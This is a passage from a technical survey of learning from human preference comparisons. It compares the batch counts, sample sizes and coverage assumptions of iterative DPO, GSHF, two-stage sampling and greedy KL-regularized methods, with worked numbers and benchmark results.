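$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{t_0}^1)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{\kappa^2m}}+\beta\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big[\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}^{-1}},$$

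again minus a KL term. Here $\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the undivided difference covariance matrix of the offline data and the online data up to that round, and $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)}/\kappa$. The first term comes from the argument above with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the enhancer. The learner samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ directly, so this part of the proof does not need the second step, which replaced $\pi^*$. The second term is the price of not exploring, and the data have to keep it small.

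Xiong and colleagues therefore assume that the offline data cover the direction from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\pi^*$. For some exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$,

$$(mT)^{1-\alpha}\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big[\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}\le C_{\mathrm{cov}}.$$

The second term is then at most $\beta\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(mT)^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=1/2$, the number of online comparisons needed is

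$$\frac{d^2+d\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}^2}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. In the version of the theorem that uses this assumption, the first term appears as $\sqrt{d^2/(\kappa^2m)}$, but the proof gives $\sqrt{d/(\kappa^2m)}$, and only that agrees with the sample size Xiong and colleagues report.

They justify $\alpha\approx1/2$ by citing Llama 2, which used 1.5 million offline comparisons and 1.4 million online ones. If the offline data vary enough along the required direction, $\alpha$ depends mainly on the ratio of the logarithms of the two sizes, and these sizes give $\alpha\approx0.498$. But the sizes don't show whether the data vary that much. A million comparisons between similar, mediocre responses could leave the direction toward $\pi^*$ almost untested, which would make $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ very large.

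If the offline data cover the direction as well as this assumption requires, the pessimistic offline algorithm described earlier already has a guarantee of the same order as the second term. Xiong and colleagues therefore ask whether the online data are needed, and they answer with the matrix $\Sigma_{\mathrm{all}}$. Online comparisons also test the required direction once the main agent resembles $\pi^*$. For example, suppose that one in a hundred of the 1.5 million offline comparisons has a unit difference along this direction and the others have none. If all 1.4 million online comparisons had such a difference, adding them would reduce the norm about tenfold. Xiong and colleagues expect such improvements in many typical cases but do not prove a rate for them.

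## How many batches are needed

Xiong and colleagues' guarantee for GSHF uses about $d\log d$ batches, because the proof requires enough data to test every feature direction. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that GSHF requires on the order of $d$ batches, as Kim and colleagues describe it. Later analyses need only a few batches, and two of them need exactly two, but they assume more about the reference policy or about the learner's freedom to choose responses.

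### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues analyse a simple loop with no enhancer or exploration bonus. In each round, the learner draws both responses from the current policy, collects $m$ labels and minimizes the DPO loss on the newest batch alone. The reference policy stays at $\pi_0$ because, they argue, replacing it every round would compound the effect of the reward.

In terms of $w=\theta/\eta$, the policies are $\pi_w\propto\pi_0\exp(\langle w,\phi\rangle)$, where $\|w\|\le R=B/\eta$. The loop starts at $w=0$, which is at most $R$ away from the optimal parameter $w^*$. For $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, $R$ is 10.

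A batch is informative if its responses vary. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of $\pi$'s responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of $\pi'$ by $\pi$ is the smallest number $C_{\pi\to\pi'}$ with

$$V(\pi')\preceq C_{\pi\to\pi'}\,V(\pi).$$

A coverage of 50 means that in some direction the responses of $\pi'$ have 50 times the variance of those of $\pi$. The local coverage $C_*(r)$ is the largest value of $C_{\pi_w\to\pi^*}$ over all policies with $\|w-w^*\|\le r$. It equals 1 at $r=0$. It can be much smaller than $e^{2r}$ and never exceeds it, because the probabilities that two policies at distance $r$ assign to a response differ by at most that factor.

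Suppose the current policy $\pi_t$ has parameter error at most $r_t$. Four steps bound the error after the next round:

1. The new fit predicts preference probabilities on pairs from $\pi_t$ with a mean squared error of order $d\log(m)/m$.
2. The slope of the sigmoid turns this into an error in reward differences, at the cost of a factor of order $e^{4B}$.
3. The two responses are independent draws from $\pi_t$, so the mean squared error in their reward difference is $2\eta^2(w_{t+1}-w^*)^\top V(\pi_t)(w_{t+1}-w^*)$.
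4. Replacing $V(\pi_t)$ by $V(\pi^*)$ costs a factor $C_*(r_t)$. A last factor $1/\lambda_*$, where $\lambda_*$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $V(\pi^*)$, gives the ordinary distance.

The result is

$$r_{t+1}^2=\frac{52\,e^{4B}d}{\lambda_*\eta^2m}\;C_*(r_t)\,\log\frac{9Bm}{\delta},$$

provided that $r_{t+1}$ is at most $R$ and $1/(2\eta)$. The old error enters only through the coverage. A better policy produces more informative comparisons, which produce a better policy, even though the learner throws the old data away.

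The factor $1/\lambda_*$ is a weak point. It is finite only if responses from the best policy vary in every feature direction, and it is always at least $d$. As $\eta$ falls, the best policy concentrates on a few responses, so $\lambda_*$ shrinks and the factor grows. In the earlier example of one good response with reference probability 0.1%, the variance under $\pi^*$ is about 0.04 at $\eta=0.1$ and about 0.000002 at $\eta=0.05$.

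### The recursion in numbers

Take the worst case $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$, and suppose the batch size makes everything in front of the coverage equal to 0.01. Then

$$r_{t+1}^2=0.01\,e^{2r_t}.$$

With an initial error of 3, the successive errors are about 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. After that the error barely changes, because the noise in a single batch limits how far it can fall.

With a batch a third as large, the factor is 0.03, and the bound rises from 3 to 3.48 and keeps rising. For the bound to shrink from 3, the factor must be below $9e^{-6}\approx0.022$, which requires about 45% of the original batch. This threshold is sensitive to the starting error, and from 2.7 the bound shrinks even with a factor of 0.03.

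A single batch could also reduce the error from 3 to its fifth-round level, but it would have to be about 315 times as large as each of the five batches. The table compares several schedules that end at the same error, with batch sizes given as multiples of the original batch size.

| Rounds | Batch sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 315 |
| 2 | 4.5, 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 1.6, 1.0, 2.1 | 4.7 |
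| 5 | 1 each | 5 |

Almost all of the saving comes from the second batch, and three batches of well-chosen sizes do slightly better than five equal batches. The saving depends on how fast coverage deteriorates. If $C_*(r)$ were $(1+r)^2$ instead of $e^{2r}$, a single batch of about 12.5 units would be enough.

### Equal and shrinking batches

The general theorem has the same two regimes as the example. If $m$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C_*(R)$, then with high probability the error after $T$ rounds satisfies

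$$\|w_T-w^*\|^2\ \le\ \max\Big\{\frac{c}{m},\ R^2q^{2T}\Big\}.$$

Here $q<1$ is a contraction factor that the analyst chooses (a smaller $q$ needs a larger batch), and $c$ collects the other constants and a logarithm. The theorem also assumes that $\sqrt{C_*(r)}$, or an upper bound used in its place, is convex in $r$. Reaching a target error $\rho$ takes on the order of $\log(R/\rho)$ rounds. With $R=10$, $\rho=0.1$ and $q=1/e$, that is five rounds. The dimension affects the batch size but not the number of rounds.

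Suboptimality in $J$ is $\eta$ times a KL divergence, and the divergence is at most the squared parameter error. An error of 0.11 at $\eta=0.1$ therefore lowers $J$ by at most about 0.0012.

The constants in the theorem are far too large for planning. With $d=10$, $\lambda_*=0.1$, $\eta=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the recursion requires about 730 million comparisons per batch to guarantee an error of 1, even with perfect coverage. The worst-case threshold is even higher, since $e^{2R}$ alone is about 485 million.

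Equal batches are also wasteful. Shrinking the error from $r$ by a constant factor requires a batch size proportional to $C_*(r)/r^2$. With $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$, this ratio is 45 at $r=3$, 7.4 at $r=1$ and 122 at $r=0.1$. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large because the target error is small, but the batches in between can be smaller.

Kim and colleagues turn this into a schedule for the case where $C_*(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$. The batch size falls geometrically for about $\log R$ rounds, and then one large batch follows. The number of rounds no longer depends on the target accuracy, and the total sample size is of the order of the first batch plus the last. In the example, following the five one-unit batches with one batch of 98 units would reduce the error by another factor of ten, for a total of 103 units. Two equal batches would need 114 units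 each to reach the same error.

Kim and colleagues reduce the label noise by having the learner read reward differences directly from a reward model instead of sampling a winner. The error then falls like $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt m$ until it reaches the reward model's own error. They develop this for general function classes because, with linear rewards and exact differences, the learner could solve for the parameter after one modest batch and would not need to iterate.

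### One batch from the reference policy

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learner that draws all its pairs from $\pi_0$, because two upper bounds alone would be weak evidence of how a single batch compares with several.

The hard case has one prompt and $d$ responses, each with its own feature. The best policy is nearly uniform, but the reference gives almost all its probability to one response. With $R=10$ and $d=10$, each of the other nine has a probability of about 0.0045%, and only about 0.08% of the pairs contain any of them. For $n$ comparisons, the expected divergence satisfies

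$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\ \gtrsim\ \min\Big\{\frac{C_*(R)}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\Big\}.$$

In this bound $C_*$ measures distance by the sum of absolute coordinate differences, and it is of order $e^R$.

For a parameter error $\rho$, such a learner needs at least about $C_*(R)/\rho^2$ comparisons. The on-policy learner needs about $R^2/\rho^2$ or $C_*(R)\log(R/\rho)$, whichever is larger. With $C_*(R)=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ and $\rho=0.1$, and ignoring constants and dimension factors, the first learner needs 2.2 million comparisons and the on-policy learner about 100,000. Poor coverage still increases the number of comparisons the on-policy learner needs, because its first batch also comes from $\pi_0$, but $C_*(R)$ no longer multiplies $1/\rho^2$. The bounds leave a gap of order $d$ in the dimension, so the advantage is clear for large $R$ and small $\rho$ but uncertain for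 moderate values.

The lower bound results from restrictions on where the response pairs come from, rather than from the number of rounds itself. It does not apply to a learner that can choose its responses more freely.

### Two rounds with a designed sampler

G-optimal design is a classical method for deciding where to take measurements. For feature vectors $\psi$ that span $d$ dimensions, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution $\mu$ over them achieves

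$$\max_\psi\ \psi^\top M(\mu)^{-1}\psi=d,\qquad M(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim\mu}[\psi\psi^\top],$$

and that no distribution does better. Measurements drawn from $\mu$ leave no direction badly tested.

Comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues adapt the method in two stages. They first find, for each prompt, a distribution over responses that minimizes the largest value of

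$$\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,\pi)\|^2_{V(x,\pi)^{-1}},$$

where $V(x,\pi)$ is the feature covariance for that prompt alone. The minimum is again $d$. They then subtract each prompt's mean under this distribution, which gives centered features $\phi^g(x,a)$, and compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all prompt–response pairs with the centered features. The prompts follow the second design and the responses follow the first. The combination, $\pi^g$, is the preferential G-optimal design.

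In the earlier example with responses O, X and Y and features $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the design for the prompt gives each response probability 1/3, however rare it is under the reference. If Y has a reference probability of 1%, the design raises the variance along its feature from about 0.01 to 0.22.

The centered features satisfy $\|\phi^g(x,a)\|^2_{V(\pi^g)^{-1}}\le d^2$ for every prompt and response. One factor of $d$ comes from the design for a single prompt, which gives $d\,V(x,\pi^g)\succeq\phi^g(x,a)\phi^g(x,a)^\top$. Averaging this inequality over the global design gives $d\,V(\pi^g)\succeq M(\mu)$. The other factor of $d$ comes from the global design. It is not known whether some choice of prompts achieves order $d$ instead of $d^2$.

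Training then takes two rounds of DPO. Each batch comes half from the current policy and half from $\pi^g$. In the first round, the design half controls the error on every response:

$$|\langle w_1-w^*,\phi^g(x,a)\rangle|\ \le\ d\,\|w_1-w^*\|_{V(\pi^g)}.$$

Once the right-hand side is below a constant, the new policy gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under $\pi^*$, so the coverage is also a constant. In the second round, the half from the current policy is nearly as informative as a sample from $\pi^*$. When rewards are bounded, batches of about $dR^2/\rho^2$ comparisons are enough to reach an error $\rho$ of order $1/d$ or less in the norm of $V(\pi^*)$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the coverage of the reference policy or on $\lambda_*$. For a suboptimality of $\epsilon$, each batch has on the order of $d/(\eta\epsilon)$ comparisons.

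Even the second round is not strictly necessary. By the same inequality, the error after one round in the norm of $V(\pi^*)$ is at most $d$ times the error in the norm of $V(\pi^g)$. A single batch that is $d^2$ times larger (100 times for $d=10$) therefore gives the same accuracy as two rounds.

Computing $\pi^g$ is difficult. Standard convex optimization methods such as Frank–Wolfe quickly find a good approximation to a single design, but the construction needs one for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid this. For language models, a bigger obstacle is that each design ranges over all possible texts. The learner must also be free to choose prompts instead of taking them from $d_0$. But it can compute the design once, before training, whereas GSHF needs a new enhancer in every round. The paper's experiments do not include the designed sampler.

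### Two rounds with a good reference policy

Zhao and colleagues also need only two rounds, and their learner samples only from ordinary policies. The learner first collects $m$ comparisons of responses from $\pi_0$, fits a reward and computes the Gibbs policy. It then collects $n$ comparisons of responses from that intermediate policy and refits the reward on all the data.

This requires an assumption about the reference policy $\pi_0$, expressed through a coefficient $D^2$. Take the difference between any two candidate rewards and remove any part that depends only on the prompt. $D^2$ is the smallest number such that theNOTE squared difference at any single prompt and response is always at most $D^2$ times the average variance of the difference under $\pi_0$. For linear rewards, $D^2$ is at most the largest value of $\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,\pi_0)\|^2$ in the norm of the inverse covariance $V(\pi_0)^{-1}$.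 An ideally spread reference achieves a $D^2$ of order $d$.

With $\eta$ as the penalty weight, the two stages need

$$m\approx\frac{D^2}{\eta^2}\,e^B\log N_{\mathcal R},\qquad n\approx\frac{1}{\eta\epsilon}\,e^B\log N_{\mathcal R},$$

where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. For linear rewards its logarithm is of order $d$.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below $\eta$ everywhere. Then every Gibbs policy between the estimate and the truth has probabilities at most $e^4\approx55$ times those of the intermediate policy, so samples from the intermediate policy suffice for the final estimate. A reward error of $\eta$ is an error of 1 in the scale of $w$, which is also where the coverage in Kim and colleagues' recursion becomes a constant. Two-stage sampling reaches this accuracy in one stage, which requires a good reference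 policy, while the on-policy loop reaches it gradually.

Coverage affects only the first stage. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, leaving out the common factors, $D^2=10$ gives $m=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$. Raising $D^2$ to 1,000 increases $m$ to 100,000 and leaves $n$ unchanged. Under a different assumption, which limits the probability ratios of policies near $\pi_0$, the coverage factor multiplies both $m$ and $n$.

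Zhao and colleagues contrast their two iterations with hybrid methods, which they say take on the order of $A$ online rounds for a problem with $A$ possible actions. They see a practical benefit in separating labelling from training, because people can label one large batch while the model stays fixed.

### What few rounds cost in regret

The results so far concern the quality of the final policy. The number of rounds matters more for regret, which also counts poor responses during training.

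Dueling bandits are the simplest model of this problem. A learner repeatedly compares two of $K$ options, and its regret in each comparison is the average of the two options' gaps to the best one in win probability. There are no prompts, features or KL penalty. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, allow $T$ rounds for $N$ comparisons. Their basic algorithm compares every remaining pair $N^{t/T}$ times in round $t$ and drops any option that clearly loses. If one option beats all others, its regret is at most of order

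$$\frac{K^2N^{1/T}\log N}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. For every algorithm, some problem forces a regret of order $KN^{1/T}/(T^2\Delta)$.

The factor $N^{1/T}$ is larger with fewer rounds because a learner that commits to a batch keeps comparing options that the first few labels would have ruled out. For a million comparisons, the factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three, 10 with six and 2.7 with fourteen. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) gives an algorithm that comes close to the best sequential regret with about $\log N$ rounds. No algorithm can keep the regret logarithmic in $N$ if the number of rounds is of smaller order than $\log N/\log\log N$. On several real datasets, the paper's algorithm with $\log N$ rounds did almost as well as algorithms that update after every comparison.

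A less demanding target needs fewer batches. Suppose the policy after $n$ comparisons is suboptimal by about $1/\sqrt n$, and the target is a total regret of about $\sqrt N$. For $N=1{,}000{,}000$, the learner can update its policy after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 comparisons. Each of the five batches then adds at most about 1,000 to the regret. The number of batches grows only like $\log\log N$. According to *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026), this is the minimal order for near-optimal regret in linear bandits. Algorithms for the contextual case also achieve this order when prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, but they rely on G-optimal design.

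Batch sizes have to grow for this to work. If $N=1{,}000{,}000$ comparisons are split into ten equal batches, the first 100,000 come from the starting policy. If that policy is suboptimal by 0.1, they alone add 10,000 to the regret, ten times $\sqrt N$. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that keeping the regret of order $\sqrt N$ with equal batches takes about $\sqrt N$ policy updates. Nuoya Xiong, Wang and Yang (2023), in *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, prove an upper bound of the same form, of order $\sqrt{dN}+dN/T$ for $T$ equal batches.

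None of this limits a developer who pays annotators and keeps only the final model.

### Lower bounds from multi-step problems

Reinforcement learning has lower bounds on the number of rounds needed to find even one good policy, but the best-known ones are for problems in which actions change what the learner sees next.

In the linear setting that Qiao and Wang study, an episode has $H$ steps, and the number of policy deployments must grow almost in proportion to $H$ if the sample size is to stay polynomial, because the learner has to find out how to reach the later steps before it can explore them. Their algorithm matches this with $H$ deployments and about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In this report's setting, a whole response is one action, so $H=1$ and the lower bound is trivial. For one fixed prompt and numerical rewards, their algorithm would need one deployment and about $d^2/\epsilon^2$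 samples, the same order in $d$ and $\epsilon$ as GSHF's total.

*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) proves that some infinite-horizon discounted problems need at least on the order of $\log\log d$ batches, even if each query returns exact information. In these problems, the long-term value of an action is linear in known $d$-dimensional features. The paper points out that a linear bandit needs only one batch under the same rules.

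A lower bound of more than one round therefore cannot hold for the linear comparison problem if the learner may choose its prompts and responses freely and the only requirement is a polynomial number of comparisons. One large designed batch is enough. The bounds that do apply limit the number of labels. One is the offline bound for pairs drawn from $\pi_0$. Another comes from Zhao and colleagues, who prove that for $\eta<1/4$ and small $\epsilon$, any algorithm needs in the worst case at least on the order of

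$$\min\Big\{\frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\eta\epsilon},\ \frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}$$

comparisons. No number of additional rounds gets around that.

### Round-by-round experiments

Kim and colleagues tested repeated on-policy DPO on two tasks. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model acted as the annotator. They ran five rounds with $\eta=0.1$ and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they trained the same model for five epochs on the first round's data. The on-policy model's win rate and reward clearly improved, while the comparison model stopped improving early and got worse after the first epoch. Kim and colleagues show these results only as curves.

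In the second task, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with $\eta=0.05$. They also tried a distillation method, which replaces the sampled winner with the preference probability that the reward model implies. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 31.97% before this training.

| Method | Fixed data, three epochs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
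|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 |
| Distillation | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 |

With DPO, the win rate rose by 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points over the three rounds, so the first round brought more than half of the total gain. Shrinking gains are consistent with an error that contracts each round, but three rounds are too few to confirm a geometric rate. Without length control, DPO on fixed data (41.18) scored slightly higher than two on-policy rounds (40.99) but lower than three (43.54). Training on fixed data gave higher final scores on two of the six other benchmarks, ARC (by 1.1 points) and TruthfulQA (by 1.6 points).

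These experiments show that fresh on-policy data help, but they don't show how often to update. Every on-policy round brings new labels, so in the summarization task the five-round model learned from five times as many labelled comparisons as its competitor. A direct test would divide the same number of labels into one, two, five or more batches. The recursion predicts a large gain from the second batch and little from later ones if the first batch is above the threshold.

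### The guarantees side by side

The table below states all results in terms of the suboptimality $\epsilon$ in $J$. It treats the reward bound $B$ and the curvature constant as fixed and omits logarithmic factors, except in the number of rounds. Some of the difference in totals is unrelated to the number of rounds. The analysis of GSHF gives a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$, while the other upper bounds use the curvature of the KL penalty to get $1/(\eta\epsilon)$. For $d=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, $d^2/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million and $d/(\eta\epsilon)$ is 100,000.

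| Method | Rounds | Batch size | Total comparisons | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF with the uncertainty-maximizing enhancer (Xiong and colleagues) | about $d$, up to logarithms | $d/\epsilon^2$ | $d^2/\epsilon^2$ | exact search for the enhancer in every round |
| On-policy DPO, equal batches (Kim and colleagues) | $\log\frac{1}{\eta\epsilon}$ | $\frac{d}{\lambda_*}\max\{C_*(R),\frac{1}{\eta\epsilon}\}$ | same order | $\pi^*$ varies in every feature direction |
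| On-policy DPO, shrinking batches (Kim and colleagues) | $\log\frac1\eta$ | first $\frac{d}{\lambda_*}C_*(R)$, last $\frac{d}{\lambda_*\eta\epsilon}$ | sum of the two | as above, and $C_*(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$ |
| DPO with preferential design (Kim and colleagues) | 2 | $\frac{d}{\eta\epsilon}$ | same order | free choice of prompts and responses, a design over all of them, $\epsilon$ at most of order $\eta/d^2$ |
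| Two-stage mixed sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 | first $\frac{dD^2}{\eta^2}$, then $\frac{d}{\eta\epsilon}$ | sum of the two | reference covers every response, with coefficient $D^2$ |
| Any method that samples only from $\pi_0$ (lower bound, Kim and colleagues) | 1 | at least $\frac{\eta\,C_*(R)}{\epsilon}$ | same | worst case, small $\epsilon$ |

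## Learning without deliberate exploration

On-policy DPO and two-stage sampling, described in the previous section, use no exploration bonus, but their guarantees depend on how well the best policy or the reference policy covers the features. Later work shows that the KL penalty alone can supply exploration when rewards are bounded. In greedy sampling, the learner draws responses from the Gibbs policy of its current reward estimate, as the main agent does in GSHF, and never seeks out uncertain responses. Its performance depends mostly on the KL weight $\eta$.

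### Randomness that the penalty preserves

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the formula for the Gibbs policy, both the factor $e^{r(x,a)/\eta}$ and the normalizer $Z(x)$ then lie between 1 and $e^{1/\eta}$, so for every prompt and response

$$e^{-1/\eta}\ \le\ \frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{1/\eta}.$$

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward can permanently stop choosing a good action after a few unlucky observations. With the KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability. For example, if a response has probability 1% under the reference and $\eta=1$, every Gibbs policy gives it at least 0.37%. Ten thousand draws contain it at least 37 times on average, even if its current estimated reward is far too low. At $\eta=0.1$,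 the guaranteed probability is only about one in 2.2 million.

The probabilities that two Gibbs policies give to the same response differ by at most a factor of $e^{2/\eta}$. This factor is about 7.4 at $\eta=1$ and $4.9\times10^8$ at $\eta=0.1$. Greedy sampling introduces it into most of the bounds below, because the proofs use data from one Gibbs policy to control errors under another.

### From squared error to logarithmic regret

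The bounds in earlier sections made the suboptimality proportional to the reward error. Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved a sharper inequality, and the later papers build on it. If $\hat\pi$ is the Gibbs policy of the estimate $\hat r$, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac1\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat r(x,a)-r^*(x,a))^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the Gibbs policy of some weighted average of $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The error appears squared because $J$ is flat at its maximum, so a small move away from the best policy costs very little.

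An exact version shows where the square comes from. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$, and let $\pi_s$ be the Gibbs policy of $r^*+s\Delta$, which moves from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. Writing the suboptimality as $\eta$ times the divergence between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ and differentiating the log-normalizer twice gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac1\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big)\,ds .$$

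The variance doesn't depend on any part of the error that is determined by the prompt alone, so comparisons can control the whole expression. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and $\eta=0.5$, the true reward difference was 0.5, the estimate was 0, and the learned policy's loss was 0.060. An estimate of 0.25 would halve the error and reduce the loss to 0.014.

Now suppose that after $t$ comparisons the mean squared error is at most $c/t$, which is the usual rate for a well-specified model. The main agent's regret over $T$ comparisons is then at most about

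$$\frac c\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1t\ \le\ \frac c\eta\,(1+\log T).$$

For a million comparisons, the sum is about 14. With the older kind of bound, the loss per round falls like $1/\sqrt t$, and the sum is about 2,000.

The learner's data control the squared error under the policies that collected them, but the inequality uses the squared error under $\pi'$. The papers handle this mismatch in different ways. For linear rewards, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also bounds the average suboptimality by the squared error divided by the KL weight, plus an error term that grows with the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy.

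### Optimism and the eluder dimension

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, bridged this gap with optimism. Their learner, KL-UCB, observes a numerical reward for each response. It fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus that is larger for responses whose reward is less certain, and samples from the Gibbs policy of the sum. With high probability, this sum is at least as large as the true reward for every response. When it is, the expression for the squared error is largest at the policy the learner uses, so $\pi'$ can be removed from the bound without adding a factor of $e^{2/\eta}$. The regret is then at most a constant times $1/\eta$ times the sum of the squared bonuses.

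To bound this sum for general reward functions, they use the eluder dimension. It measures how often a new observation can still be surprising after everything the learner has seen. The uncertainty of a response, given earlier data, is

$$U_t(x,a)=\sup_{r_1,r_2}\ \frac{|r_1(x,a)-r_2(x,a)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(r_1(x_i,a_i)-r_2(x_i,a_i)\big)^2}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ range over the candidate rewards. It is large if two candidates agree on the old data but disagree on the new response. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest possible value of $\sum_{t\le T}\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over all sequences of prompts and responses. For comparisons, the definition uses reward differences between the two responses in place of rewards.

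For linear rewards, the uncertainty is at most the norm of the feature vector, or of the feature difference, in the inverse covariance matrix (after rescaling $\lambda$). The elliptical potential lemma then gives an eluder dimension of order $d\log T$. With $d=10$, a million comparisons and a regularizer of 1, the eluder dimension is at most about 260. It is far larger for some nonlinear reward classes.

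In terms of the KL weight $\eta$, the regret of KL-UCB is of order

$$\frac{d_E}{\eta}\,\log\frac{N T}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards. This is logarithmic in $T$ if $d_E$ counts as a constant. For linear rewards, $\log N$ is also of order $d$ up to logarithms, so the bound is about $d^2/\eta$ times $\log^2T$. The learner therefore needs about $d^2/(\eta\epsilon)$ observations for suboptimality $\epsilon$, compared with $d^2/\epsilon^2$ in the analysis of GSHF.

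The theorem concerns numerical rewards. Zhao and colleagues (2025) remark that standard techniques extend it to comparisons, but they leave out the proof.

### Greedy sampling from comparisons

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Shi and colleagues, later removed the bonus. Its learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood after every comparison. It draws the first response from the Gibbs policy of the estimate and the second from $\pi_0$. In the linear setting, this is Option I of GSHF with batches of one and no offline data. Xiong and colleagues had to assume offline data that cover the direction from the reference to the best policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues use the bounded probability ratio instead.

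The proof bounds the error under $\pi'$ by $e^{2/\eta}$ times the error under the learner's current policy, and then sums the squared uncertainties as in the optimistic analysis. The resulting regret is at most

$$\frac{4e}{\eta}\,e^{2/\eta}\,d_E\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The main-text theorem shows only a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$, but the appendix derives the larger factor above. The factor in front of $d_E$ is about 80 at $\eta=1$ and about 50 billion at $\eta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dependence on $\eta$ is fundamental.

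They also prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset. If all pairs come from $\pi_0$, a greedy learner reaches suboptimality $\epsilon$ after

$$n=\frac{6e}{\eta\,\epsilon}\,e^{2/\eta}\,\log\frac N\delta$$

comparisons. No pessimism is needed, because the penalty already keeps every candidate policy within a bounded ratio of the policy that produced the data. The result also complicates the case for the online version: a single batch from the starting model has a bound of the same form, without the eluder dimension.

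### Identifying the best response

The regularized objective depends partly on how precisely the policy sets its probabilities. In the example above, an estimated difference of 0.25 instead of 0.5 already ranks the two responses correctly, yet the policy still loses 0.014 in $J$. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures only the ranking. The loss in each round is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest estimated reward. The learner still samples both responses from its current Gibbs policy and refits after every comparison.

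The sum of these losses stays bounded however long training lasts if two conditions hold. First, the class of candidate rewards must be compact and contain only continuous functions. Second, there must be a margin, meaning that under every candidate reward, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed amount. A candidate that ranks the wrong response first then predicts the comparisons worse than the true reward does by a fixed amount. The probability that the learner still selects such a candidate falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the losses have a finite sum.

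The margin condition rules out the standard linear model, in which $\theta$ ranges over the ball $\|\theta\|\le B$. The ball contains zero, where all responses tie. The problem remains after removing a neighborhood of zero, because a continuous path between two parameters with different best responses must pass close to a tie. The theorem can still apply to a finite list of well-separated linear rewards.

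The bound also contains a higher power of the factor introduced by greedy sampling. If rewards centered under the reference policy have absolute value at most 1, the constant grows at least like $e^{8/\eta}$. This is about 3,000 at $\eta=1$ and about $5\times10^{34}$ at $\eta=0.1$, so boundedness has little practical meaning when the penalty is weak. The result is more useful for explaining why a reward model can rank the top responses correctly long before the policy's probabilities have settled.

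### Bounds without the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, return to the regularized value and analyse the same algorithm as Wu and colleagues. They leave out the uncertainties entirely. Maximum likelihood guarantees that the squared errors of the current estimate, summed over all past sampling policies, stay below a constant times $\log(NT/\delta)$. Each of those policies is within a factor $e^{2/\eta}$ of $\pi'$. Averaging over the past rounds therefore gives an error under $\pi'$ of order

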